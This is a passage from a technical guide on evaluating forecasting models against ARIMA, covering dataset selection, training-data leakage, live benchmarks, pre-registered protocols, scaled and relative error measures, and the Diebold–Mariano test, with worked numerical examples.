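The analyst should first define the population, meaning all the series the conclusion is supposed to cover. If the 20 products are the company's whole range, the company can test them all, though next year's products may differ. A company with 2,000 products could draw a random sample and record the random seed so that others can draw the same sample.

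A small random sample may contain very few products of a rare kind. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 products sell steadily, 300 are strongly seasonal and 100 sell only occasionally. A random sample of 60 would include about three occasional sellers. A stratified sample takes a fixed number from each group, say 20, and then weights the groups by their true size:

$$\bar g = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\bar g_k$$

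Here $\bar g_k$ is the average gain in group $k$, $N_k$ is the number of products in that group and $N$ is the total. If the adaptive model's average gains are 1% on steady products, 4% on seasonal ones and −6% on occasional ones, the weighted gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × (−6) = 1.1%. Without the weights, the average over the 60 products would be −0.3%, and the company would conclude that ARIMA is better.

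Exclusion rules also change the population of series being tested. Ebrahim and colleagues set a minimum length, which raised the median history in their M4 sample to 281 months, compared with 202 for all monthly M4 series. TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA was largest when they shortened the histories to 24 months, so the minimum length probably favoured ARIMA.

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) selects 30 datasets for public availability, variety of domains, sufficient length and earlier use in forecasting benchmarks. Earlier use in benchmarks makes it more likely that a pretrained model was trained on the data. The study also reduces each large collection to one series. It takes up to 50 series from most collections, drops the shortest quarter, puts the rest on a common scale and averages them. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual series, so a result for the averaged series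 may not hold for any of the original ones.

The timing of such rules matters as much as their content. In the 20-product example, someone who had already seen the errors could keep only the 11 products with ratios below 1 and report that the adaptive model had the lower error on every product, or keep the other nine and report the same for ARIMA. Even a reasonable-sounding rule, such as leaving out products that the company discontinued during the test, can have a similar effect if the analyst adopts it after seeing the results.

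### How far selection can change the winner

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much a researcher can change the ranking of forecasting methods by choosing the datasets. They ran seven classical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and six neural networks on 13 benchmark datasets. They then ranked the methods by percentage error on subsets of the datasets and checked which methods came first on at least one subset of a given size.

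| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | Not stated | 77% |

Depending on which four datasets are chosen, any of six of the 13 methods could come first. Papers that introduce new models typically use three to six datasets, so four is a realistic number. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th on individual datasets, but could still look best on a suitable choice of five. Exponential smoothing and another neural network, NHITS, had the best median rank over all the datasets, and exponential smoothing was the steadier of the two.

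These percentages show what a researcher could achieve by searching for a favourable subset, not how often researchers do this or how often four randomly chosen datasets would give the wrong winner. Roque and colleagues also estimate that going from three to six datasets reduces the risk of naming the wrong best method by about 40%. Using more datasets helps, but fixing the selection rule in advance addresses the problem more directly.

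### One test period is one draw of events

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 products over the same 12 months, and a recession starts in the fourth month. It affects most of the products at once, so the test shows how well the models forecast during that recession. Adding another 1,000 products would not show how well they forecast during a different one. In the macroeconomic test by Ebrahim and colleagues, all 101 series share a single forecast origin. Interest rates had fallen during 2024, and TimesFM-3 extended the fall much too far on several series. An origin a year earlier would have come before that fall.

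An adaptive model may do slightly worse than ARIMA in calm periods, because it reacts to noise, but much better after a sudden shift. Suppose its average loss differential is −1 in calm months and +10 in turbulent ones. If a quarter of the test months are turbulent, the overall average is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. If one month in 20 is turbulent, it is −0.45. The test should therefore include both kinds of month, and the report should give their results separately. The analyst should define turbulence without using the forecast errors, for example as a large change in total sales. The analyst should also not assume that the next few years will have the same mix of calm and turbulent months.

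However, the adaptive model will not necessarily beat ARIMA in a turbulent month. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows forecasts of the Potomac River's flow made just before it dropped rapidly. The forecasts from all the highlighted models, including pretrained networks and ARIMA, fell too slowly.

### When the test data are in the training data

Another problem is that a pretrained network may have trained on the test months, which is called leakage. An ARIMA model uses one series up to the forecast origin, so a correctly run test gives it no later information. Leakage therefore helps only the pretrained model and makes its errors relative to ARIMA's too low.

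Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets they found, about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to train some models and to test others on supposedly unseen data. Dataset names don't reliably reveal such overlaps, since the same electricity data appear as both "Electricity" and "ECL", and some copies have a different scale or frequency.

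A small overlap between the training and test data can matter a good deal. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment by Taha Aksu and others with two versions of Moirai, a pretrained network. One version was trained on none of the test data, and the other, an earlier release, was trained on 0.1% of it. The error measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of the actual value. The averages below come from the published figures for each dataset and model size.

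| Horizon | MAPE without overlap | MAPE with overlap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Medium | 74% | 59% | 15 |
| Long | 125% | 96% | 29 |

The average difference was 4 points for the smallest version of the network and 34 for the largest, as one would expect if larger networks memorise more. The exact differences are uncertain. The two versions were trained on different collections, which may account for part of the gap. Six pairs of figures also appear twice in the published results under different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

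A network can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test dates, even if it never trains on the test series. In an experiment with Madrid transport data, the test series was metro ridership, and the training data contained only other series, such as bus and train ridership. The mean absolute error on the metro was 248 when the training series ran through the test period and 439 when they stopped before it.

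Nearly all the training series in the Madrid experiment resembled the metro series, so Meyer and colleagues also tried a case where few of them resembled the target. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500, which was not in the training set. Extending the seven indices through 2020 lowered the average error during the crash from 217 to 190 index points, with improvement in eight of ten runs. The advantage was limited to the crash, which the indices had in common. After 1 May 2020, the average errors were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7.

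The second kind of leakage matters even to a company with private sales data. The sales histories of its 20 products are unlikely to be in any public training collection, but TimesFM-3's training data include Google search trends to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views to November 2023. Searches for a product may well rise and fall with its sales. Starting the test in January 2024 avoids this overlap, at least for the sources that Google has documented.

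### Remedies and their costs

Meyer and colleagues propose that every test observation be later than the last observation used to train any model in the comparison. Other remedies give weaker protection but are easier to apply.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated series | Training on the exact test series | Real series may behave differently |
| Series observed after training | Training on the test values or on other series from the same dates | Few test dates, and developers do not always disclose when the training data end |
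| Withheld data | Direct training on the outcomes | Organisers must limit submissions and hide the errors on each series |
| Live forecasting | Any use of the outcomes | Months of waiting, and data feeds to maintain |
| Replacing leaked results | Credit for known overlaps | Reliance on disclosure, and scores that partly belong to another model |

TimesFM-3 could not have trained on the series that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, although its training data include other artificial series, perhaps of similar types. The larger concern is whether the simulated series are realistic. The researchers used measures such as trend and seasonal strength to check how many real M4 series had a close counterpart among the simulated ones. With fixed settings for each type of series, 48.5% did, and varying the settings at random raised this to 75.8%.

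Waiting for new observations makes the test realistic but leaves little data. Nicolaysen ran the comparison twice. On 361 origins in 2025, where leakage was possible, the three networks had a MAPE 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than the two baselines. On the 14 origins after the release of the newest network, the gap was similar, at 0.73 to 1.33 points. The smallest detectable difference was 0.41 points in the long test but 2.99 in the short one, so the short test cannot confirm the gain or rule out that leakage inflated the 2025 result. The seasonal ARIMA was also a weak baseline in 2025, because its coefficients were estimated from data that ended in December 2023.

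New public datasets only temporarily reduce the risk of testing a model on data it was trained on. In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2025) assembled series from outside the known training collections. They expect later models to train on these series, so they plan to keep replacing the test data.

Shchur and colleagues accept that public data will leak into training sets, so they require anyone who submits a pretrained model to their benchmark to report which datasets it trained on. On tasks that use those datasets, they replace the model's scores with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model with no reported overlap. They do this because dropping the affected tasks for one model would mean scoring different models on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. For one model, Moirai-2.0, the substitution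 affects 28% of the tasks. In a comparison between one adaptive model and ARIMA, it is simpler to drop the leaked series for both and report how this changes the population of series.

Shchur and colleagues allow a model trained on daily data to be tested on an hourly version of the same data. Meyer and colleagues would count this as leakage, because both versions contain the same trends and events. The stricter view seems safer when the dates overlap.

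### Live benchmarks in 2026

Live benchmarks collect each forecast before the outcome exists. *TS-Arena* gives all participants the latest observations at the start of each round, and they must submit their forecasts before the next observation arrives. For 15-minute data, they have 14 minutes. The platform rejects late entries and calculates the errors once the whole forecast horizon has passed. Its first long-running rounds cover only energy data. *Impermanent* (2026) applies the same principle to GitHub activity.

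Wen and colleagues use a broader collection of data, with 17 datasets from 11 domains, including weather, finance and river flow. Models can join the evaluation at any time, and they score each model only on outcomes published after it joins. They compare pairs of models on the forecasts that both made. The first published results cover one month and ten of the datasets, since the other seven had occasional gaps. Seven of the eight pretrained models had a better average rank than ARIMA on squared error, and Toto-1.0 had a worse one.

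Three static benchmarks rank Chronos-2 first for probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of outcomes with their probabilities. In the live results, it ranked near the bottom of the pretrained models. Wen and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks miss some weaknesses that appear in live use. That may be right, but one month is a short test, and Chronos-2 still had the second-best average rank on squared error. In four weekly rankings of probabilistic forecasts, four different models, including Chronos-2, each ranked first once. A live test removes leakage, but it must run for a long time to include many different events.

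### What to write down before the first forecast

A protocol set in advance limits the analyst's freedom to make choices that favor one model. Nicolaysen publicly timestamped the design, the analysis code and the smallest detectable difference before running any of the networks, and used the difference between the two baselines in 2025 to estimate how much the results would vary. Under the protocol, a gap below the smallest detectable difference counts as "not determined", not as proof that the models are equal.

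Ebrahim and colleagues fixed five hypotheses before forecasting but did not say what results would confirm or refute them, so they had to judge that afterwards. They recorded their departures from the plan, including their decision to drop a test intended for the real data because three forecast origins per series gave it too little power. Such a record lets an analyst correct a bad plan without hiding the change.

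For the 20 products, the company could have written the following before its first forecast:

- Series: all 20 products. If the company discontinues one, it stays in the test until its last month of sales.
- Origins: eight, every three months from December 2023 to September 2025, each with a three-month horizon. The company selects and estimates ARIMA again at every origin.
- Data: sales as recorded at each origin. The outcome is the figure on record three months after the month ends.
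- Loss: the absolute error, averaged for each product and divided by ARIMA's average.
- Main test: whether the average gain over the 20 products differs from zero, at an error rate of 5%. Results for single products are secondary.
- Margin of practical interest: a 3% reduction in error, below which a new system would not repay its cost.
- Decision: switch if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gain lies above 3%, keep ARIMA if it lies below 3%, and otherwise extend the test.

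## Measuring the gain on each series and averaging it

The company's protocol divides the adaptive model's average absolute error on each product by ARIMA's. Without this kind of scaling, the result of the comparison depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the company also forecasts its monthly revenue, in dollars, and its return rate, in percent. ARIMA misses revenue by $2.00 million on average and the return rate by 0.8 points, while the adaptive model misses them by $2.02 million and 0.4 points. If we average the errors with revenue in dollars, the adaptive model is 1% worse, and halving the error on the return rate makes no visible difference. If we write revenue in millions, the averages are 1.40 for ARIMA and 1.21 for the adaptive model, so the adaptive model is 14% better.

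A few series can dominate the root mean squared error when it is computed over many series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount how Arnold Zellner named a Bayesian method the most accurate in the first M-competition because it had the lowest root mean squared error over the 1,001 series. Chris Chatfield then showed that five of the series largely determined that ranking. Armstrong and Collopy also ranked forecasting methods on separate subsamples of about 20 series and checked whether the rankings agreed. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20 for the root mean squared error and 0.53 for a geometric mean of relative errors. By their calculation, the root mean squared error would need 170 annual series to be as reliable as the geometric mean was with 18.

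### Putting the errors on a common scale

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average error by the error that a naive forecast made on the same series in the past. For one series with $T$ past values and a horizon of $H$,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{(|e_1| + \dots + |e_H|)\,/\,H}{(|d_{m+1}| + \dots + |d_T|)\,/\,(T-m)}$$

where $e_h$ is the error of the forecast $h$ steps ahead, $m$ is the seasonal period (1 for data without a seasonal pattern), and $d_t$ is the change in the series between time $t-m$ and time $t$. The units cancel. The errors of 0.914 for TimesFM-3 and 0.923 for ARIMA on the M4 series are average MASE values. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squares instead:

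$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(e_1^2 + \dots + e_H^2)\,/\,H}{(d_{m+1}^2 + \dots + d_T^2)\,/\,(T-m)}}$$

Suppose a product without a seasonal pattern sold 100, 104, 102, 106 and 104 units in the past five months. Its absolute monthly changes were 4, 2, 4 and 2, with a mean of 3 and a mean square of 10. Over the next three months, ARIMA misses by 3 units each month, while the adaptive model is exactly right in the first two months and misses by 6 units in the third.

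| Measure | ARIMA | Adaptive model | Adaptive divided by ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| RMSSE | √(9/10) = 0.95 | √(12/10) = 1.10 | 1.15 |

The adaptive model's error is a third lower on one measure and 15% higher on the other. Absolute errors are the appropriate measure if a miss of 6 units is twice as bad as a miss of 3, and squared errors are appropriate if it is four times as bad.

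The last column contains the relative error, which the company's protocol defines with absolute errors. For series $i$,

$$r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{adaptive}}}{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{ARIMA}}} = \frac{\text{MASE}_i^{\text{adaptive}}}{\text{MASE}_i^{\text{ARIMA}}}$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error. The naive error is in both MASE values, so it drops out.

A MASE above 1 does not prove that a model is worse than the naive forecast. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), which proposed the measure, scaled errors at every horizon by the naive method's one-step errors. Forecasting a year ahead is harder than a month ahead, so a one-year forecast could have a MASE of 2 and still be more accurate than a naive forecast over the same year.

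### Where the denominators fail

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE because the usual measures failed on ordinary data. They tested four simple forecasting methods on three real series, including monthly sales of a lubricant, and MASE was the only measure they compared that could be used for all three. Each of the others required dividing by zero on at least one series, for instance where two consecutive values were the same.

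MASE has the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose a product sold 50 units in each of 23 months and 51 in the next. The average past change is 1/23 of a unit, so a miss of 5 units gives a MASE of 115. If ARIMA misses by 5 and the adaptive model by 4, and both have a MASE of 1 on each of 19 other products, their averages over the 20 products are 6.70 and 5.55. The adaptive model appears 17% better because its error is one unit smaller on a single, nearly flat product. The relative error on that product is 0.8, which is not extreme. RMSSE has the same problem, though ARIMA's value here is lower, at 24.

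The denominator of MASE is noisy when the history is short. With two years of monthly data, it is calculated from only 12 year-on-year differences. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated many series from one seasonal ARIMA process and found that the denominator's standard deviation across series was 33% of its mean with 24 observations per series, and 9% with 200. MASE values are therefore imprecise on short seasonal series, though the ratio between two models' values is much less affected.

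A relative error works for a series with a flat history, but it is unreliable when ARIMA's error is close to zero. If ARIMA misses by 0.01 units on average and the adaptive model by 0.1, the ratio is 10, although no planner would notice the difference. If ARIMA makes no error, the ratio is infinite or undefined.

The risk is greater if we take a ratio for every forecast, as Armstrong and Collopy do. If the model forecasts 120, the benchmark forecasts 105 and the outcome is 115, the ratio is 5/10 = 0.5. Benchmark forecasts are sometimes exactly right by luck, and then the ratio is undefined because the benchmark's error is zero. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, describe a further problem, using two methods whose errors have the same variance. The first method makes many small errors and a few very large ones, while the second has normally distributed errors.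 The geometric mean of the single-forecast ratios is about 0.69, a 31% advantage for the first method, but its mean absolute error is only 20% lower and the two methods are equal on squared error. Davydenko and Fildes therefore average the errors within each series before dividing, and they find that the distortion becomes negligible with more than four forecasts per series. The company's protocol provides 24 per product.

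Another drawback of the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is that it favours low forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes give the example of sales that are equally likely to take any value between 10 and 50. The best forecast under a symmetric loss is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE, because the same error is a larger percentage of sales when sales are low.

### Matching the loss to the forecast

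A comparison can go wrong even on a single series if the loss does not fit the kind of forecast. Suppose a product sells nothing in seven months out of ten and 5 units in each of the other three. Its mean monthly sales are 1.5 units and the median is 0.

| Forecast every month | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 (the mean) | 2.1 | 5.25 |

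The median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean minimises the expected squared error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a comparison can be badly misleading when the error measure doesn't match the type of forecast. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the true process and always gives the correct mean, while another always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. When the informed forecaster gives the median instead, their error falls to 0.86.

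The same thing happened to TimesFM-3 on the simulated series of intermittent demand, which consist mostly of zeros. Its point forecast is a median, whereas ARIMA's is normally a mean. Ebrahim and colleagues added some very simple forecasts to the comparison, including one that always predicts zero. The ranges below cover four lengths of history.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every time | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
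| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |
| Average of past demand | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

Judged by MASE alone, TimesFM-3 reduced the error by 22–27% relative to the best general-purpose classical method. But always forecasting zero had an even lower MASE at every length, and a shop that ordered stock on either forecast would keep running out. Using the mean of TimesFM-3's predicted distribution instead of its median removed its advantage on MASE and made its RMSSE about as good as ARIMA's. The network and its predicted distribution were the same in both rows of the table, so the apparent gain depended entirely on whether the point forecast matched the metric's loss.

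The right loss depends on how the company uses the forecasts. If it adds them up to plan total production, it needs forecasts of the mean. A hundred products like the one that sells 1.5 units a month will together sell about 150 units a month, but their medians add up to zero. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe a contest to forecast Walmart's daily unit sales, in which many series consist largely of zeros. They chose RMSSE because the aim was to forecast average sales, and absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero. They computed the denominator only from each product's first sale onwards, because the zeros before its launch would have made past changes look too small.

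If running out costs more than having stock left over, the company needs neither the mean nor the median. It needs a quantile, a level that sales will stay below with a given probability $q$. If sales turn out to be $y$, the quantile loss, or pinball loss, of a forecast $\hat y^{(q)}$ is

$$\rho_q = \max\{\,q\,(y-\hat y^{(q)}),\ (1-q)\,(\hat y^{(q)}-y)\,\}$$

Suppose the forecast for the 90% quantile is 130 units. If sales are 140, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and if they are 120, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. This loss suits a product for which each unit of missed demand costs nine times as much as an unsold unit. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, so Shchur and colleagues double it to make the two equal.

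Analysts usually score a whole probabilistic forecast by averaging the loss over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% and dividing by the MASE denominator, so flat and short histories cause the same problems as before. On the intermittent series, TimesFM-3 scored 0.288–0.325 and ARIMA 0.341–0.380. ARIMA's quantiles came from a normal distribution, which gives some probability to negative sales. Using the quantiles of past demand as the forecast scored 0.282–0.314, slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. However, the simulated demand in each period did not depend on earlier demand, which is the most favourable case for this method.

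### Averaging the ratios

Suppose the adaptive model has half of ARIMA's error on one product and twice ARIMA's error on another. The relative errors are 0.5 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so the adaptive model looks 25% worse. If we put the adaptive model in the denominator, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and now ARIMA looks 25% worse. The geometric mean avoids the contradiction:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i\right)^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln r_i\right)$$

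It is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases. In general, swapping the models turns $G$ into $1/G$.

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, made this argument about computer benchmarks, where engineers often express running times relative to a reference machine. With the geometric mean, the choice of reference does not affect the ranking. This helps when a benchmark reports only ratios to a third method. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of 98 forecasting tasks, divides each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. If an adaptive model scored 0.70 and ARIMA 0.80, the adaptive model's geometric mean relative to ARIMA would be 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Arithmetic means cannot be divided in this way to get the mean ratio. *DPAL* (2026), a study of models that keep adapting while they forecast financial series, also uses the geometric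 mean, over 120 combinations of dataset, model and horizon.

Davydenko and Fildes apply the argument to forecasting and use part of it to criticize MASE. When every series has the same number of forecasts, the average MASE is an arithmetic mean of ratios to the naive method, which makes the naive method look better than it is. They recommend the geometric mean of relative errors, weighting each series by its number of forecasts. Their data come from a European maker of household and personal care products, whose managers adjusted 4,779 computer-generated sales forecasts for 412 products. The table gives each error before and after adjustment to show whether the adjustments helped.

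| Measure | Upward adjustments | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE, without the most extreme 2% | 31.0% → 40.6% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| Geometric mean relative error | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The upward adjustments look harmful, helpful or useless depending on the error measure in each row. They did the most damage in months when demand turned out low, and dividing by demand to get a percentage magnifies those errors. The median percentage error does not reflect the size of the larger errors, which may be the costly ones. By the geometric mean, the managers reduced the error by 4% when they raised a forecast and by 10% overall.

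The skill score turns the geometric mean into a gain. Shchur and colleagues define it as

$$S = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\big(\text{clip}(r_i;\,0.01,\,100)\big)\right)$$

where clipping replaces any ratio below 0.01 by 0.01 and any ratio above 100 by 100. Without clipping, a single perfect forecast record would have a ratio of 0, the geometric mean over all series would be 0, and the skill score would be 100% whatever happened elsewhere.

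Clipping removes the infinity, but a single extreme ratio can still change the skill score a lot. The skill score for the 20 products is 12.4%. If the ratio on the first product were 0 instead of 0.30, clipping would raise it to 0.01 and the skill score would be 26%. Narrower limits also change the original result. With limits of 0.5 and 2, the ratios of 0.30 and 0.42 both become 0.5, and the skill score falls to 9.3%.

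The limits should also be reciprocals, as 0.01 and 100 are. Armstrong and Collopy used 0.01 and 10, so a hundredfold improvement counts in full but a hundredfold deterioration counts as only tenfold. An analyst should fix the limits in advance and report how many series they affect.

### When total cost matters

With the geometric mean, halving the error counts equally on every series. Armstrong and Collopy point out that reducing an error from 40 to 20 then counts the same as reducing it from 10 to 5, and for this reason they consider relative errors a poor guide to managers' decisions.

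Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objects more forcefully, calling the geometric mean "consistently wrong" as a measure of computer performance. Smith uses an example from Fleming and Wallace, in which two programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X needs 20 and 40 units of time for them, Y needs 10 and 80, and Z needs 40 and 20. Y is the slowest by weighted average time (28, 38 and 32 for X, Y and Z) but the fastest by weighted geometric mean (26.4, 23.0 and 30.3). Someone who has to wait for both programs cares about the total time, so Smith's rule is to add up the times before dividing. Fleming and Wallace also accept adding up raw times, and they argue for the geometric mean when the results are already ratios.

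The rule carries over to forecasting if the errors have a common unit such as money. Let $c_i$ be the cost of one unit of error on series $i$. The ratio of total costs is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,\text{MAE}_i^{\text{adaptive}}}{\sum_i c_i\,\text{MAE}_i^{\text{ARIMA}}} = \sum_i \omega_i r_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{c_i\,\text{MAE}_i^{\text{ARIMA}}}{\sum_j c_j\,\text{MAE}_j^{\text{ARIMA}}}$$

This is an arithmetic mean of the relative errors, weighted by each series' share of the cost of ARIMA's errors. It is also consistent, because swapping the models and recomputing the weights gives $1/C$. Suppose ARIMA misses by 1,000 units on one product and 10 on another, the adaptive model misses by 1,100 and 5, and every unit of error costs the same. The geometric mean of the relative errors, 1.1 and 0.5, is 0.74, a 26% improvement, but the total error rises 9%, from 1,010 to 1,105.

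Companies seldom know the cost of a forecast error for every product, so they often use sales value instead. In the M5 competition, Makridakis and colleagues weighted each series' RMSSE by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data, because a retailer gains most from accurate forecasts of the products that earn the most revenue. Such weights can make a comparison less stable. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the ranking of methods changed between similar datasets and found the M5 setup less reliable than other measures. A company may still prefer sales weights if they better reflect what errors cost it, but it will need more data to reach a firm conclusion.

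### Three averages for the 20 products

The 20 relative errors support very different headlines:

| Average | Value | Reduction in error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.876 | 12% | What is the average proportional change, if halving and doubling the error cancel out? |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.916 | 8% | How much would total cost fall, if ARIMA's errors cost the same on every product? |
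| Median | 0.99 | 1% | What happens on a product in the middle of the list? |

The geometric mean gives "12% better" and the median gives "1% better", and both are correct. The median depends only on the products in the middle of the list, so it would still be 0.99 if the three smallest ratios were 0.90. Those three products strongly affect the geometric mean, because the logarithm of 0.30 is about 16 times as far from zero as the logarithm of 1.08.

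The arithmetic mean also depends on which model's error is the denominator. Dividing ARIMA's errors by the adaptive model's gives a mean ratio of 1.23, which makes ARIMA look 23% worse, whereas the original ratios make the adaptive model look only 8% better. The geometric mean of the inverted ratios is 1.14, the reciprocal of the original 0.876, so the comparison is the same in either direction.

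The company's protocol calls for "the average gain" without specifying which average to use. The company's margin of practical interest is 3%, and the estimated gain is above it with the geometric or arithmetic mean but below it with the median. Because the company derived that margin from the cost of a new system, the total cost of forecast errors is the relevant quantity if the company can estimate it. If the three products with the smallest ratios account for 5% of the cost of ARIMA's errors and the other 17 share the rest equally, switching all 20 products would reduce the total cost by 2.7%, just short of the margin. If those three products accounted for 40%, the reduction would be 23%. Without any cost figures, the geometric mean is the more defensible choice because it doesn't depend on which model is in the denominator, but the company should have specified it before the first forecast.

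## Testing the difference on a single series

The fourth product in the company's list has a relative error of 0.90. That 10% advantage rests on 24 monthly forecasts, and a few lucky months could have produced it even if ARIMA and the adaptive model are equally good for this product. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test. Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed it in a working paper, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, and it became standard after its publication in 1995. The test works with almost any loss function, and the forecast errors may be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two models. Correlation between the models is important here because a strike or a cold spring usually makes both miss in the same direction.

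### From loss differentials to a test statistic

The test uses only the loss differentials $\delta_t$, ARIMA's loss minus the adaptive model's, so it requires no knowledge of how either model works. With one forecast from each of $n$ origins, their mean is

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t$$

and the null hypothesis is that the expected differential is zero. To judge whether $\bar\delta$ is far from zero, we need its sampling variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms, so

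$$\text{Var}(\bar\delta) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\gamma_0 + 2(n-1)\gamma_1 + 2(n-2)\gamma_2 + \dots\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\big[\gamma_0 + 2\gamma_1 + 2\gamma_2 + \dots\big]$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials and $\gamma_k$ is their autocovariance at lag $k$, the covariance between differentials $k$ origins apart. The expression in brackets on the right is the long-run variance. If the differentials are independent, every autocovariance is zero and the formula reduces to the usual $\gamma_0/n$.

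Forecast errors from neighbouring origins share surprises, such as the June warehouse strike in the earlier example. If the company forecasts sales three months ahead every month, the forecast from the end of March for June misses the surprises of April, May and June. The forecast from the end of April for July misses those of May, June and July, so the two errors have two months of surprises in common. The March and May forecasts share only the June surprise, and the March and June forecasts share none. In general, errors at horizon $h$ overlap when their origins are fewer than $h$ steps apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore estimate the long-run variance from the autocovariances up to lag $h-1$:

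$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar\delta}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and $n$ is large, $DM$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The approximation requires the differentials to have a stable mean and variance, and the dependence between them to fade toward zero as the dates get further apart.

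Take a product with a longer record than the other 20. The company has forecast its sales three months ahead from 40 successive monthly origins, and it measures absolute errors in thousands of units. The mean differential is 0.20, the variance is 0.36, and the autocovariances are 0.18 at lag 1 and 0.09 at lag 2. An analyst who ignored the overlap would calculate

$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.36/40}} = 2.11$$

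with a p-value of 0.035, and would report a significant gain. The long-run variance, however, is 0.36 + 2 × (0.18 + 0.09) = 0.90, which gives

$$DM = \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.90/40}} = 1.33$$

and a p-value of 0.18. Because the long-run variance is 2.5 times the ordinary one, the 40 forecasts determine the mean about as precisely as 16 independent forecasts would.

The result is still slightly too favourable, because the estimated variance tends to be too small in short samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997:

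$$DM^* = DM\,\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

They also replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. In the example, the factor is √(35.15/40) = 0.937, so the statistic falls to 1.25. The critical value is 2.02 and the p-value is 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from a loss of about 120 units a month to a gain of about 520, so the data provide very little evidence about which model is better for this product.

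The correction is larger when there are fewer forecasts relative to the horizon. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies it to about 206 inflation forecasts from machine-learning models and from the Phillips curve, an equation that links inflation to unemployment. With that many forecasts, the correction lowers the statistic at horizon 3 by about 1%. With 25 forecasts at horizon 12, it would lower the statistic by 46%.

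An analyst can also avoid most of the overlap by spacing out the origins, as the company's protocol does. Averaging the absolute errors within each quarter then gives eight non-overlapping differentials per product. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) similarly averages daily error differences within each month to obtain a series with minimal autocorrelation. For such differentials, $h$ is effectively 1 and the corrected test is the ordinary t-test of a mean.

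### When there are only a few origins

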